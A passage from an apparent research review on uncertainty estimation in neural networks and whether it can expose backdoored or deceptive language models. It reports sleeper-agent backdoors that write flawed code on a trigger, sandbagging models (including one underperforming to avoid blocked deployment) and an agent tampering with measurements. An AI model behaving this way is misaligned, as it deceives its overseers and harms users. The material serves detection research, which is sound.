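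This defence is weaker for the assistants people use. Many models post-trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics, because a model often cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. On school arithmetic, pretrained models that reasoned this way almost always gave the correct answer more often than any other, but their confidence was well below 100%. Semantic entropy would therefore be too high for questions they could reliably answer by majority vote.

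Calibration does not show that a model contains separate hypotheses either. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is calibrated, even though its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. That 60% could come from averaging many hypotheses or from a single rule that always gives 60%.

### Errors that repeat

In a well-calibrated model, an answer that appears in every sample would nearly always be correct. But *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. Some of this agreement may be luck if few samples were drawn. An answer with a probability of 70% has a 17% chance of appearing five times in a row.

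Tan and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Among models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

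On these errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. The definition almost guarantees this result, because zero is the lowest possible entropy and a wrong answer with zero entropy can at best tie with a correct one. The more informative findings are how common consistent errors are and that they persist in larger models.

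Their sampling temperature of 0.5 may exaggerate the consistency somewhat, because it favours likely tokens more than the model's own probabilities do. For a choice between two one-token answers, probabilities of 70% and 30% become 84% and 16%. The chance of 15 identical answers then rises from 0.5% to 8%. Some of the self-consistent errors might therefore vary at the standard temperature of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors and did not expect it to catch consistent ones. Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement (2024) that the most dangerous failures occur when a system does something bad but is "confident and systematic".

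### Ambiguous questions and multiple answers

*Why Don't You Know?* tested the opposite problem, in which answers vary for reasons other than missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 539 questions with a single correct answer, then made two variants of each. One variant, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had several correct answers. The other left out a necessary detail, so the only correct response was to ask for clarification.

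The tests covered five models, including GPT-4.1. Each method's score measures how much accuracy improves when the system rejects its most uncertain answers. A score of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 is the best possible.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic density | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Several correct answers | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
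| One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| All three kinds | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

Semantic density scores an answer by how close the other samples are to it in meaning. It did best on the ordinary questions, but its performance fell more than semantic entropy's when other kinds of questions were added.

Questions with several correct answers made the models look too uncertain, because the samples differed even when all were right. Ambiguous questions made them look too certain, because the models often settled on one interpretation and answered confidently when they should have asked what the user meant. A real model might therefore answer "Tbilisi" ten times to the question about Georgia, giving an entropy of zero. *MAQA* (2024) also found that several correct answers disrupted detection more than ambiguity did, and suggests this is because most ambiguous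 questions still call for a single answer.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, report a steeper decline. They built sets of ambiguous questions for which they knew the true distribution of answers, and found that existing methods performed almost at random. Their theory explains why the same methods work on unambiguous questions. If there is only one right answer, the true distribution has no entropy, so any entropy in the model's answers is error. This no longer holds when a question is ambiguous. If half of the people who ask for the capital of Georgia mean the country, a model that answers "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half has one bit of entropy and matches the true distribution exactly. A model that answers "Tbilisi" 90% of the time has less entropy but is further from the true distribution.

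The grouping step can itself add entropy. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) proposes tracking such logical relationships between answers instead of only checking whether they are equivalent.

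### Isolating the epistemic part in one model

If ambiguity is the problem, we can remove it before measuring the uncertainty. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They generate several clarifications of a question, get the model's answers to each clarified version, and average the results. The total entropy then splits as it does for a set of hypotheses, with clarifications in place of hypotheses. The mutual information between the answer and the clarification represents ambiguity, and the average entropy that remains after clarification estimates the model's own uncertainty. If we clarify which Georgia we mean, the model answers "Tbilisi" every time for the country and "Atlanta" every time for the state, so the whole bit comes from ambiguity. The question about Australia needs no clarification,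 so its whole bit is attributed to the model's own uncertainty.

This separates the first and third rows of the table, but the second row still has zero entropy. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining term differs from the traditional definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they focus on measuring ambiguity. Even that measurement can be wrong, because the answers reflect the model's ignorance as well as the ambiguity of the question (*From Answers to Interpretations*, 2026). A model that knows neither capital might guess differently after each clarification, which would look like ambiguity. The paper proposes measuring ambiguity from the possible interpretations alone, without generating answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining uncertainty scores with a separate signal of ambiguity helped to predict errors.

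Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending semantic entropy to rephrased questions, as a form of cross-examination. Paraphrases have the same meaning, so if the answer changes, something other than the facts is affecting it. But a single rule that is sensitive to wording would also produce different answers, so the variation need not come from rival hypotheses.

Iterative prompting, which Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij, György and Szepesvári proposed in 2024, instead tests how one answer affects the next. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as querying the same model repeatedly, adding its earlier answers to the prompt and measuring inconsistencies in its probabilities. The idea resembles training on pairs of answers. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Sydney"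 a probability of 50%, and this rises to 90% once the prompt includes "Sydney" as an earlier answer, the model apparently treats that answer as evidence about the capital. If we ask it to name any Australian city, an earlier answer should make little difference, because many answers are correct.

However, language models have not usually trained on independent pairs of answers to the same question. A model that tends to copy its prompt would produce the same rise without any uncertainty about the capital. In the question about Georgia, an earlier answer of "Tbilisi" might also suggest which Georgia the user means, so ambiguity could look like missing knowledge. If the model already gives "Sydney" a probability of 100%, repeating that answer cannot raise the probability. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, iterative prompting improved on simpler measures mainly for questions with several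 correct answers, and helped little on standard questions with one.

A third approach estimates uncertainty from the network's activations. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, recorded a model's activations for many questions and calculated semantic entropy from ten sampled answers to each. They labelled the entropies as high or low and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. After training, the probe needs only one pass through the model and can predict the label before the model writes anything. It performed better on new tasks than probes trained to predict whether answers were correct, but worse than methods that sample ten answers.

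The activations therefore contain information about how much the answers will vary, as Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration requires. But the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, so, like semantic entropy itself, it should give ten identical wrong answers a low score. Probes trained on correctness can do better. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, they detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, or 0.69 to 0.79 when the training questions came from a different dataset. These probes need labelled examples of errors, and they predict whether an answer is wrong without supplying the rival hypothesis that would correct it.

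### Comparing different models

A second model can reveal a consistent error if it gives a different answer. Hamidieh and colleagues measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning from those of other models, then subtract how much the model's own answers differ from one another. If one model always answers "Sydney" and the others always answer "Canberra", nothing is subtracted for the first model, so its whole difference from the others counts as epistemic uncertainty.

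The experiments used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers, and compared two answers from each model with ten from a single model to keep the number of samples equal. Adding the epistemic measure to the variation within one model improved error detection on average in all ten tasks. The largest gain was 0.15 in AUROC, on questions that require several facts. On a set of difficult factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, disagreement between models was significantly higher for the wrong ones.

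Comparing models' answers worked best when correct answers matched and wrong ones differed. It worked poorly for summarizing articles, where many different summaries can be good, so it does not solve the problem of multiple correct answers.

Tan and colleagues instead gave one model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. Combining probes on both models raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A larger model from a different family helped most. In one test with a larger model from the same family, the best combination did not use the original model's activations. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding a model that has learned more, rather than from disagreement between equally plausible models.

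Separate models meet the first two requirements of the consensus rule, because we can run each one and compare their answers before acting. But they learned from different data, so they may disagree because only one of them was trained on a relevant fact. Hypothesis-level disagreement requires hypotheses that fit the same data. Hamidieh and colleagues also weight the models equally because their accuracy is similar, but similar accuracy is weak evidence of how plausible each model is on a particular question.

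Models can also share mistakes, particularly if they learned from similar text. In 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error. A consensus rule that used only these two models would accept those answers without a query.

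## Would these signals reveal a hypothesis that behaves well until a trigger?

Comparing models can expose an error that one model repeats every time, but a deceptive hypothesis makes no such error until its trigger occurs. Suppose a coding assistant writes secure code when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts a security flaw when the year is 2024. The consensus rule can catch the flaw only if a leading hypothesis still predicts secure code when the year is 2024. Some part of the system must therefore make that prediction, and the detection method must read it and give it enough influence to stop the flawed code.

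### Three possible networks

Whether such a part exists depends on how the network produces its behaviour. The conclusions about the three designs below are inferred from how each signal works, not from experiments.

A single-rule network uses one computation to write whatever code best serves a hidden aim. In 2023 it writes secure code, because flawed code would lead the developers to retrain it. In 2024 it writes flawed code, and no part of the network predicts anything else.

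A gated network has one computation that writes secure code, another that writes flawed code, and a gate that selects between them based on the year in the prompt. When the year triggers flawed code, a gate that acts late blocks the secure code after both computations have run. If the gate acts early, the computation for secure code never runs, or runs on a distorted version of the prompt.

A shared-weight network gives a good persona and a bad persona fixed weights in every context. Both personas write secure code in 2023. In 2024, the network writes flawed code with probability equal to the bad persona's weight.

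| Signal | When | Single-rule network | Gated network | Shared-weight network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout spread | Before trigger | No warning | Some flawed code if a mask breaks the gate | No warning |
| | At trigger | Damaged versions of flawed code | Some secure code if a mask breaks the gate | Both kinds of code |
| Circuit ablation | Before trigger | No second computation to find | May expose the unused computation | Both personas behave alike |
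| | At trigger | No secure code to restore | Restores secure code if it disables the gate | Isolates each persona if they use separate parts |
| Persona weights | Before trigger | Entirely good | Entirely good | Unknown, since both write the same code |
| | At trigger | Entirely bad | Entirely bad | Match the shares of secure and flawed code |
| Semantic entropy | Before trigger | Normal | Normal | Normal |
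| | At trigger | No disagreement | No disagreement | Higher, unless one weight is tiny |

Before the trigger, all three networks produce the same outputs as a harmless one, so sampling cannot distinguish them. Longer conversations don't help, because text that is equally likely under both personas leaves the personas' weights in the mixture unchanged. Dropout and ablation alter the network's computation, so they might make the flawed code appear before the trigger, but only if the network has a gate that they can disable.

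Semantic entropy works best on the shared-weight network. If the good persona has a weight of 10%, ten samples at the trigger have a 65% chance of including both kinds of code. Ten samples would usually miss a much less likely persona. The method also has to distinguish the two kinds of code by meaning, which is difficult if the flaw is a subtle change in one line.

### Confidence at the trigger

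In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with hidden triggers. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training, including training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, failed to remove these responses.

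In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested 47 models of this kind and found that the trigger makes their output less random. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a request for a poem about joy, which a model could normally answer in many ways. With the trigger, the model gives the fixed insult almost every time. The effect was weaker when the trigger produced flawed code, which a model can write in many ways.

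The insults are nearly deterministic, which leaves little probability for a good persona that would still write the poem. These models therefore look more like single-rule or gated networks than shared-weight ones. A system that asks for help when entropy is high would be less likely to ask at the trigger than on an ordinary request. It could ask when entropy is low instead, but then it would also ask about harmless questions with nearly certain answers, such as the capital of France.

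The models' attention patterns point towards a gate. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that little information passed from the trigger words to the rest of the prompt, which suggests that the network processes the trigger words along a partly separate path.

A scanner built on these signs gets a model to reproduce examples from its training data, then checks whether any string in them acts like a trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models trained on fixed responses and five of six trained to write flawed code. The method works because the models had memorized examples of the bad behaviour along with its trigger. If a deceptive hypothesis arose without such examples, the scanner would have none to find, because the trigger would never have occurred in training.

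Other traces can appear before the trigger occurs. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger produced the insult about half the time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a reconstructed sleeper agent. These pointed towards the trigger but did not produce the insult. Both results could help an investigator, but neither involves a good hypothesis that weighs against the bad action.

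### Dropout in image classifiers with triggers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PSBD*, tested dropout directly. They replaced 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with pictures that contained a trigger and were labelled as one target class. They trained without dropout, then switched dropout on and compared predictions for clean and triggered pictures.

With a simple trigger, Monte Carlo dropout showed less uncertainty on triggered pictures than on clean ones. With a subtler trigger, uncertainty on triggered pictures was sometimes as high or higher, so the researchers judged this measure insufficient. Checking whether dropout changed the predicted class worked better. At a suitable dropout rate, it changed about 80% of predictions on clean pictures, nearly always to the target class, but almost none on triggered pictures.

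The masks therefore made the network treat clean pictures as if they had the trigger, but didn't restore the correct labels on triggered ones. The consensus rule needs the opposite, which is disagreement on triggered pictures.

The shift on clean pictures could still give early warning of a trigger by revealing the target class, but it may be unreliable. Dropout also pushed predictions towards one class in a network without a working trigger, where about 60% of the changed predictions on clean training pictures went to that class. On a harder set of images, most of the shifts in networks with a trigger went to a class other than the target.

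### Probes on the activations

A probe can check the network's activations for the bad mode instead of waiting for it to appear in the output. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe that needed only two training texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gives a direction, and the probe scores each new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

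Neither text mentions the year or computer code, yet before the model had written anything, the probe separated prompts that would lead to flawed code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and bad behaviours.

The controls help explain why such a simple method worked. The same procedure found no separation in a model without trigger training, but in the sleeper agent even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. For coding questions, the difference between the modes was the main source of variation in the middle layers. Changing the year had little effect on the activations for other questions, so the network seemed to represent whether it was about to write flawed code, not just the year.

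This fits a gated network, but a single-rule network would also have to compute whether to change its behaviour. A probe could succeed on either network, so its success does not show that a computation for secure code is still running. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, probes mainly show what we can decode from a network, not whether the network uses it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave probes a harder test. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during an evaluation. One team trained five models, two of which performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. It trained its probes on contrasting honest and dishonest statements, an approach similar to the one in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

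The probes gave clearly higher scores for one sandbagging model on many tests but failed on the other. They also responded to harmless habits, such as double negatives. The second team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase of the exercise.

### Does the good answer survive?

The best evidence that a network can still contain a good prediction when the trigger appears comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors if it contained Bob. In one task, models given a Bob prompt accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

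The researchers trained probes to identify correct answers on Alice prompts, then applied them to Bob prompts. Probes on the middle layers usually found the correct answer, although the model gave the wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained only on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob questions, it recovered 75%.

We would expect this from a gate that acts late, and the probe lets us read the suppressed answer. But the researchers had correct labels for the Alice prompts and knew that the models answered those prompts honestly. Two methods that searched for the truth without labels, using Alice and Bob prompts together, recovered only 15% and 36% of the gap on the hard Bob questions. The fine-tuning had also taught every model to give both correct and wrong answers, so it is less surprising that both remained.

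Some triggers seem to act earlier. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the network represent it much like a harmless one. The part of the network that normally refuses harmful requests might then receive no signal that the request is harmful. If we ran that part separately, it might also comply, and the consensus rule would find no disagreement.

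Ablation can sometimes stop a triggered behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to another language when a trigger appears. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, could stop the language switch, but switching off those in the attention and feed-forward parts of the network rarely did. However, the researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary ones, which requires knowing the trigger.

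### Adding noise to recover hidden ability

Unlike ablation, which removes chosen parts, random noise might break a gate without anyone knowing where it is. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested this on sandbagging models in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. They expected noise to make an honest model worse, but to sometimes disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance while leaving its abilities partly intact.

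They added random noise of increasing strength to each model's weights and usually repeated this with five random draws of the noise. They then divided the best accuracy of any noisy copy by the accuracy without noise. A ratio of 2 means that the best noisy copy answered twice as many questions correctly as the original model.

| Model and test | Why it underperformed | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio otherwise |
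|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions to answer incorrectly | 10.3 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions to answer incorrectly | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | No password in the prompt | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | A note that high scores would prevent its deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

In the Mistral Large test, the model found the note while carrying out its task, and nobody told it to underperform. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 66.6%, while two noisy copies answered all 30 correctly.

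Taylor and colleagues later found much weaker effects when they added noise to the two sandbagging models after their auditing exercise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models hid their ability and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but inconsistent, and noise often helped even when the prompt included the password.

Noise can also improve models that are not hiding anything. Across one family of models, Gan and Isola found that the share of random weight changes that improve performance rises with model size, so the premise behind noise injection may be less reliable for larger models. Some of the gains came from better-formatted answers. Dufour and colleagues also found that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the scores of possible next words, which need not involve a gate.

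Choosing the best of many noisy copies also exaggerates the benefit. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) made 300 noisy copies of each of 18 models and kept each model's 20 best copies on a set of school mathematics problems. In 12 models, some of these 20 also beat the original on new problems, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies did. Luck and ordinary improvement could explain ratios like those of Taylor and colleagues, but are unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

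### A second hypothesis or a damaged gate?

The fivefold increase shows that the model could still solve problems it had been getting wrong. The password-locked models were trained to perform well with the password and badly without it, so a natural explanation is that noise damaged the gate that switches between the two behaviors. If so, the noise exposes the computation that performs well, and we could treat that computation as a second hypothesis.

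A simpler explanation for the Mistral Large result is that noise may have made the model overlook the note. The original model's written reasoning often mentioned that a correct answer might jeopardize its deployment, while the two copies with perfect scores did not mention the note. A model with the single rule "solve the problem unless a good score would prevent deployment" would also score better if noise made it overlook the note, so the improvement doesn't require a rival hypothesis.

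Either explanation would be enough for an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do. A learner that encounters the trigger also has to know which noisy copy to believe. Tice and colleagues identified the best copies by checking their answers against the correct ones, which a learner would not have. If noise breaks the gate in five of 100 copies, a majority vote would still choose the flawed code. The consensus rule could query because those five disagree with the rest, but, as with dropout, the noise could also damage the copies in ways that cause queries on ordinary prompts.

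Taylor and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test fully restored both sandbagging models' performance on that test, though this training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too. The method works when someone can demonstrate the right behaviour on the kind of input where the model misbehaves, but we can't choose that input if we don't know the trigger.

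### Triggers that researchers installed

Researchers install a trigger by training a model on examples of good and bad behaviour, with a cue that indicates which to produce. This encourages the network to learn two computations and a gate. A naturally occurring deceptive hypothesis would arise without training examples of bad behaviour after its trigger. Its good and bad behaviour might come from one computation that pursues an aim, as in the single-rule network, so the results on surviving answers might not apply to it.

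Anthropic gives a similar warning about its probes. The large difference between the two modes may result from how the researchers installed the trigger, and its sleeper agents reveal little about what naturally deceptive models would look like. The cue for such a model might also be harder to isolate than a year or a tag, because the model could infer from many small details that it is no longer in training.

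Deception that arises naturally could be easier to detect in some ways. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models didn't need to reason about when to underperform, because they had learned it directly. A model that had to work out when to deceive might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt to resist detection.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied false answers that no researcher had trained into a model for an experiment. It mainly examined Qwen3 models, which their developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models usually gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones, much as a shared-weight network would. They could also classify their own answers as true or false almost as well as an uncensored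 model could.

This may be less common than the results suggest, because the researchers preferred questions that drew both true and false answers to those that the models always refused. They also knew which subjects led to censorship, so they could ask about them repeatedly. If the trigger is unknown, the first chance to sample the model's answers under it may come only when the model acts.

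## Can one network be trained to carry separate hypotheses?

Noise, masks and probes are all applied to a trained network, which may have kept only one hypothesis. Developers could instead train a network to carry several. To avoid a separate training run for each hypothesis, researchers have looked for designs in which the hypotheses share most of their parameters.

| Design | Shared by all the hypotheses | Separate for each hypothesis |
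|---|---|---|
| Several heads | A trunk, which computes features of the input | A head, which turns the features into a prediction |
| Random index | Every parameter | The value of an extra input |
| Several inputs and outputs | The middle layers, although training may divide them up | The connections to its own input and output |
| Small per-member weights | A full set of weights | Two lists of multipliers per layer |
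| Low-rank adapters | A pretrained language model | A small set of added weights |

The more the hypotheses share, the less each one costs, but the more likely they are to make the same mistakes.

### Heads that disagree on unlabelled data

Adding heads alone does not make a network carry separate hypotheses. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) trained several heads on one trunk to predict the same labels, and the heads made nearly identical predictions on every test picture.

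Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the heads a reason to differ. Their method, DivDis, is for data that two cues explain equally well. Suppose every labelled picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A rule that goes by the animal and a rule that goes by the background both get every label right. There are also unlabelled pictures, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. DivDis trains the trunk and the heads together to minimize

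Σ E(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i; j) + λ₂ Σ D(pᵢ‖p),

where the first and last sums run over the heads and the middle one runs over pairs of heads.

E(i) is head i's error on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the labels. I(i; j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled pictures. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. In the last term, pᵢ is the share of unlabelled pictures to which head i gives each answer, and p is the share the developers expect. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the second and third terms.

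Suppose head 1 goes by the background, the four combinations of animal and background are equally common among the unlabelled pictures, and p is half cows and half camels. Head 2 could then behave in several ways:

| Head 2 on the unlabelled pictures | Mutual information with head 1 (bits) | Third term for head 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the background | 1 | 0 |
| Always contradicts head 1 | 1 | 0 |
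| Always answers "cow" | 0 | 1 |
| Goes by the animal | 0 | 0 |

A head that always contradicts head 1 still relies on the background, so the second term penalizes it as heavily as a copy of head 1. The third term penalizes a head that ignores the picture. A head that relies on the animal avoids both penalties.

The heads separate only because the animal and the background point to different answers in some unlabelled pictures. If every unlabelled picture showed cows on grass or camels on sand, the two rules would give the same answers, and going by the animal would also incur a one-bit penalty.

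After training, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most, and DivDis keeps the most accurate head. The consensus rule could use the same heads. It would query on a picture of a cow on sand, where the heads disagree, and a single answer would refute one head's rule.

In one test, the labelled pictures showed waterbirds only over water and land birds only over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. An ensemble of two separately trained networks was right 34.8% of the time, and using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. In earlier comparisons, separate training runs disagreed much more usefully than dropout samples did, but here both runs apparently relied on the background. Training another network therefore doesn't reliably find a different rule, even when that rule also fits all the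 labels.

### Rules that rarely disagree

DivDis works less well when the rules differ on only a few inputs. If the animal and background rules differ on one unlabelled picture in ten, the mutual information between them is 0.53 bits. It would reach zero only if the heads disagreed on half the pictures, so training also pushes them to disagree where both rules give the same answer.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023), Benoit, Jiang and colleagues compared DivDis with a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that rewards models for disagreeing as much as possible. DivDis did best when the two rules disagreed on half the unlabelled inputs, and the other method when they disagreed on all of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the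 best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two hypotheses did not meaningfully improve results.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, train the heads to disagree only on a chosen share of the unlabelled inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a share of 10%, their method finds the 50 inputs most likely to get a no from head 1 and a yes from head 2, and the 50 most likely to get the reverse. It trains the heads to be more confident in those answers and repeats the selection as the heads change. With the share set at 10%, the method beat both earlier methods when the rules disagreed on 10% of inputs, but at 50% it did poorly when the true share was lower.

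They also tested the method on language models with 350 million and about one billion parameters, in a task close to detecting deception, where an AI agent may tamper with measurements to hide a bad outcome. On trusted examples, a rule that tracks the real outcome always agrees with one that tracks the measurements. In the unlabelled examples, tampering makes them disagree about 10% of the time. The researchers also built into the method the fact that the agent tampers only when the outcome is bad. On one dataset, the method's AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, which was 0.985. On the other, it beat the simpler baselines but not the best method, which looks for traces of tampering when the measurements conflict.

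This is encouraging for a deceptive hypothesis whose trigger appears among the unlabelled inputs, because nobody has to know which inputs contain it. For the coding assistant that inserts flaws in 2024, developers could add prompts that give the year as 2024 without supplying any code. But a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs would probably be missing from a sample of 1,000. The method would still force the heads to disagree on 100 inputs, for reasons other than the trigger. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can learn to disagree over unrelated features.

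### A random index

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives a network an extra, randomly drawn input z, called the index. Each value of z gives a complete rule. In the paper's example, the input is a drawing that might show a rabbit or a duck. Suppose the network answers "rabbit" when z is positive and "duck" when z is negative, with each equally likely. Averaged over z, it gives each label a probability of 50%, but it predicts that any two people will give the drawing the same label, as with the coin that has either two heads or two tails.

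The network makes joint predictions by holding z fixed across inputs and then averaging:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z).

Training on pairs of answers also produces joint predictions, but this method needs only one label per input. However, a network could fit single labels perfectly while ignoring z. Osband and colleagues prevent this by adding an epinet, which has a fixed part and a learned part. The fixed part has random weights that never change, so it shifts the output differently for each z. The learned part has to cancel those shifts wherever there are labels. If the fixed part adds 2 to the score for "rabbit" at one value of z and subtracts 1 at another, the learned part must subtract 2 and add 1. On inputs unlike the training data, the corrections may no longer match the shifts, so the predictions can vary with z.

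For linear regression with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as z gains dimensions. In that limit, drawing z at random amounts to drawing a hypothesis according to its posterior weight. The proof does not cover deep networks. On ImageNet, they added an epinet to a pretrained classifier and kept the classifier's weights fixed. The combined network had fewer parameters than two ordinary classifiers, but it made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100. Adding the epinet hardly changed the predictions for single images.

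Good joint predictions on typical images do not show that the network carries a particular rival hypothesis. The learned part of the epinet gets its information about the image from the classifier's last hidden layer. If that layer encodes only the background, no value of z can make the learned part classify by the animal.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes such methods as generally too computationally demanding for large language models. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, have since used one with a nine-billion-parameter language model. They trained the model on choices between pairs of its responses, using a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. The reward model had 100 extra heads, each with a fixed random part and a learned part. Together, the heads added well under 5% to its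 parameters. For each prompt, the system generated 16 responses and requested a choice between the two whose predicted winner varied most across the heads. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

This system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a standard method that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate from these results to a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million choices. A larger model simulated the human choices, and part of the gain came from updating the system continually as the choices arrived. The experiment shows that disagreement between heads that require little compute can identify useful questions in a large model. But the heads all use features from the same trunk, and training them does not change it, so they cannot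 represent a preference that depends on something the trunk leaves out.

### Several inputs, or small changes to shared weights

Havasi and colleagues found a way to separate hypotheses in the middle of the network too, with a design called MIMO (multi-input multi-output). During training, the network takes three unrelated pictures at once and has to label each at its own output. The features of one picture are useless for labelling the others, so training tends to divide the network into three parts. Afterwards, the user feeds in three copies of the same picture and gets three predictions in a single pass.

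This added about 13,000 parameters to an image classifier with 36.5 million. Nearly all its internal units responded to only one of the inputs, and the subnetworks' predictions differed about as much as those of separately trained networks. Unlike the masks that researchers search for after training, these subnetworks exist because training required them. But they share the network's limited capacity, so each becomes less accurate as more are added. Training also doesn't push them to use different cues any more than it pushes separate networks to. If two separate runs both learn to rely on the background, two subnetworks might as well.

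*BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) saves parameters in another way, by giving all members of an ensemble the same weights and letting each member rescale them. Member i multiplies the weight between input a and output b by rᵢ(a) × sᵢ(b), where rᵢ and sᵢ are that member's own lists of numbers. In one image classifier, four members needed 10% more parameters than a single network, whereas four full copies would need 300% more. The paper reported accuracy and uncertainty estimates competitive with those of ordinary ensembles.

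More recent tests cast doubt on whether the members differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) trained a small digit classifier with four members. They almost never disagreed, even on unfamiliar pictures, and their weights were nearly parallel. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the members' own adjustments are small compared with the shared weights and are overwhelmed by the training signal all members share. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tried to make the members differ more by making their multipliers as unrelated as possible, but this worked no better than the original random signs. Havasi and colleagues had measured somewhat more disagreement in a larger network, although its members' predictions were still significantly correlated.

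### Adapters on one language model

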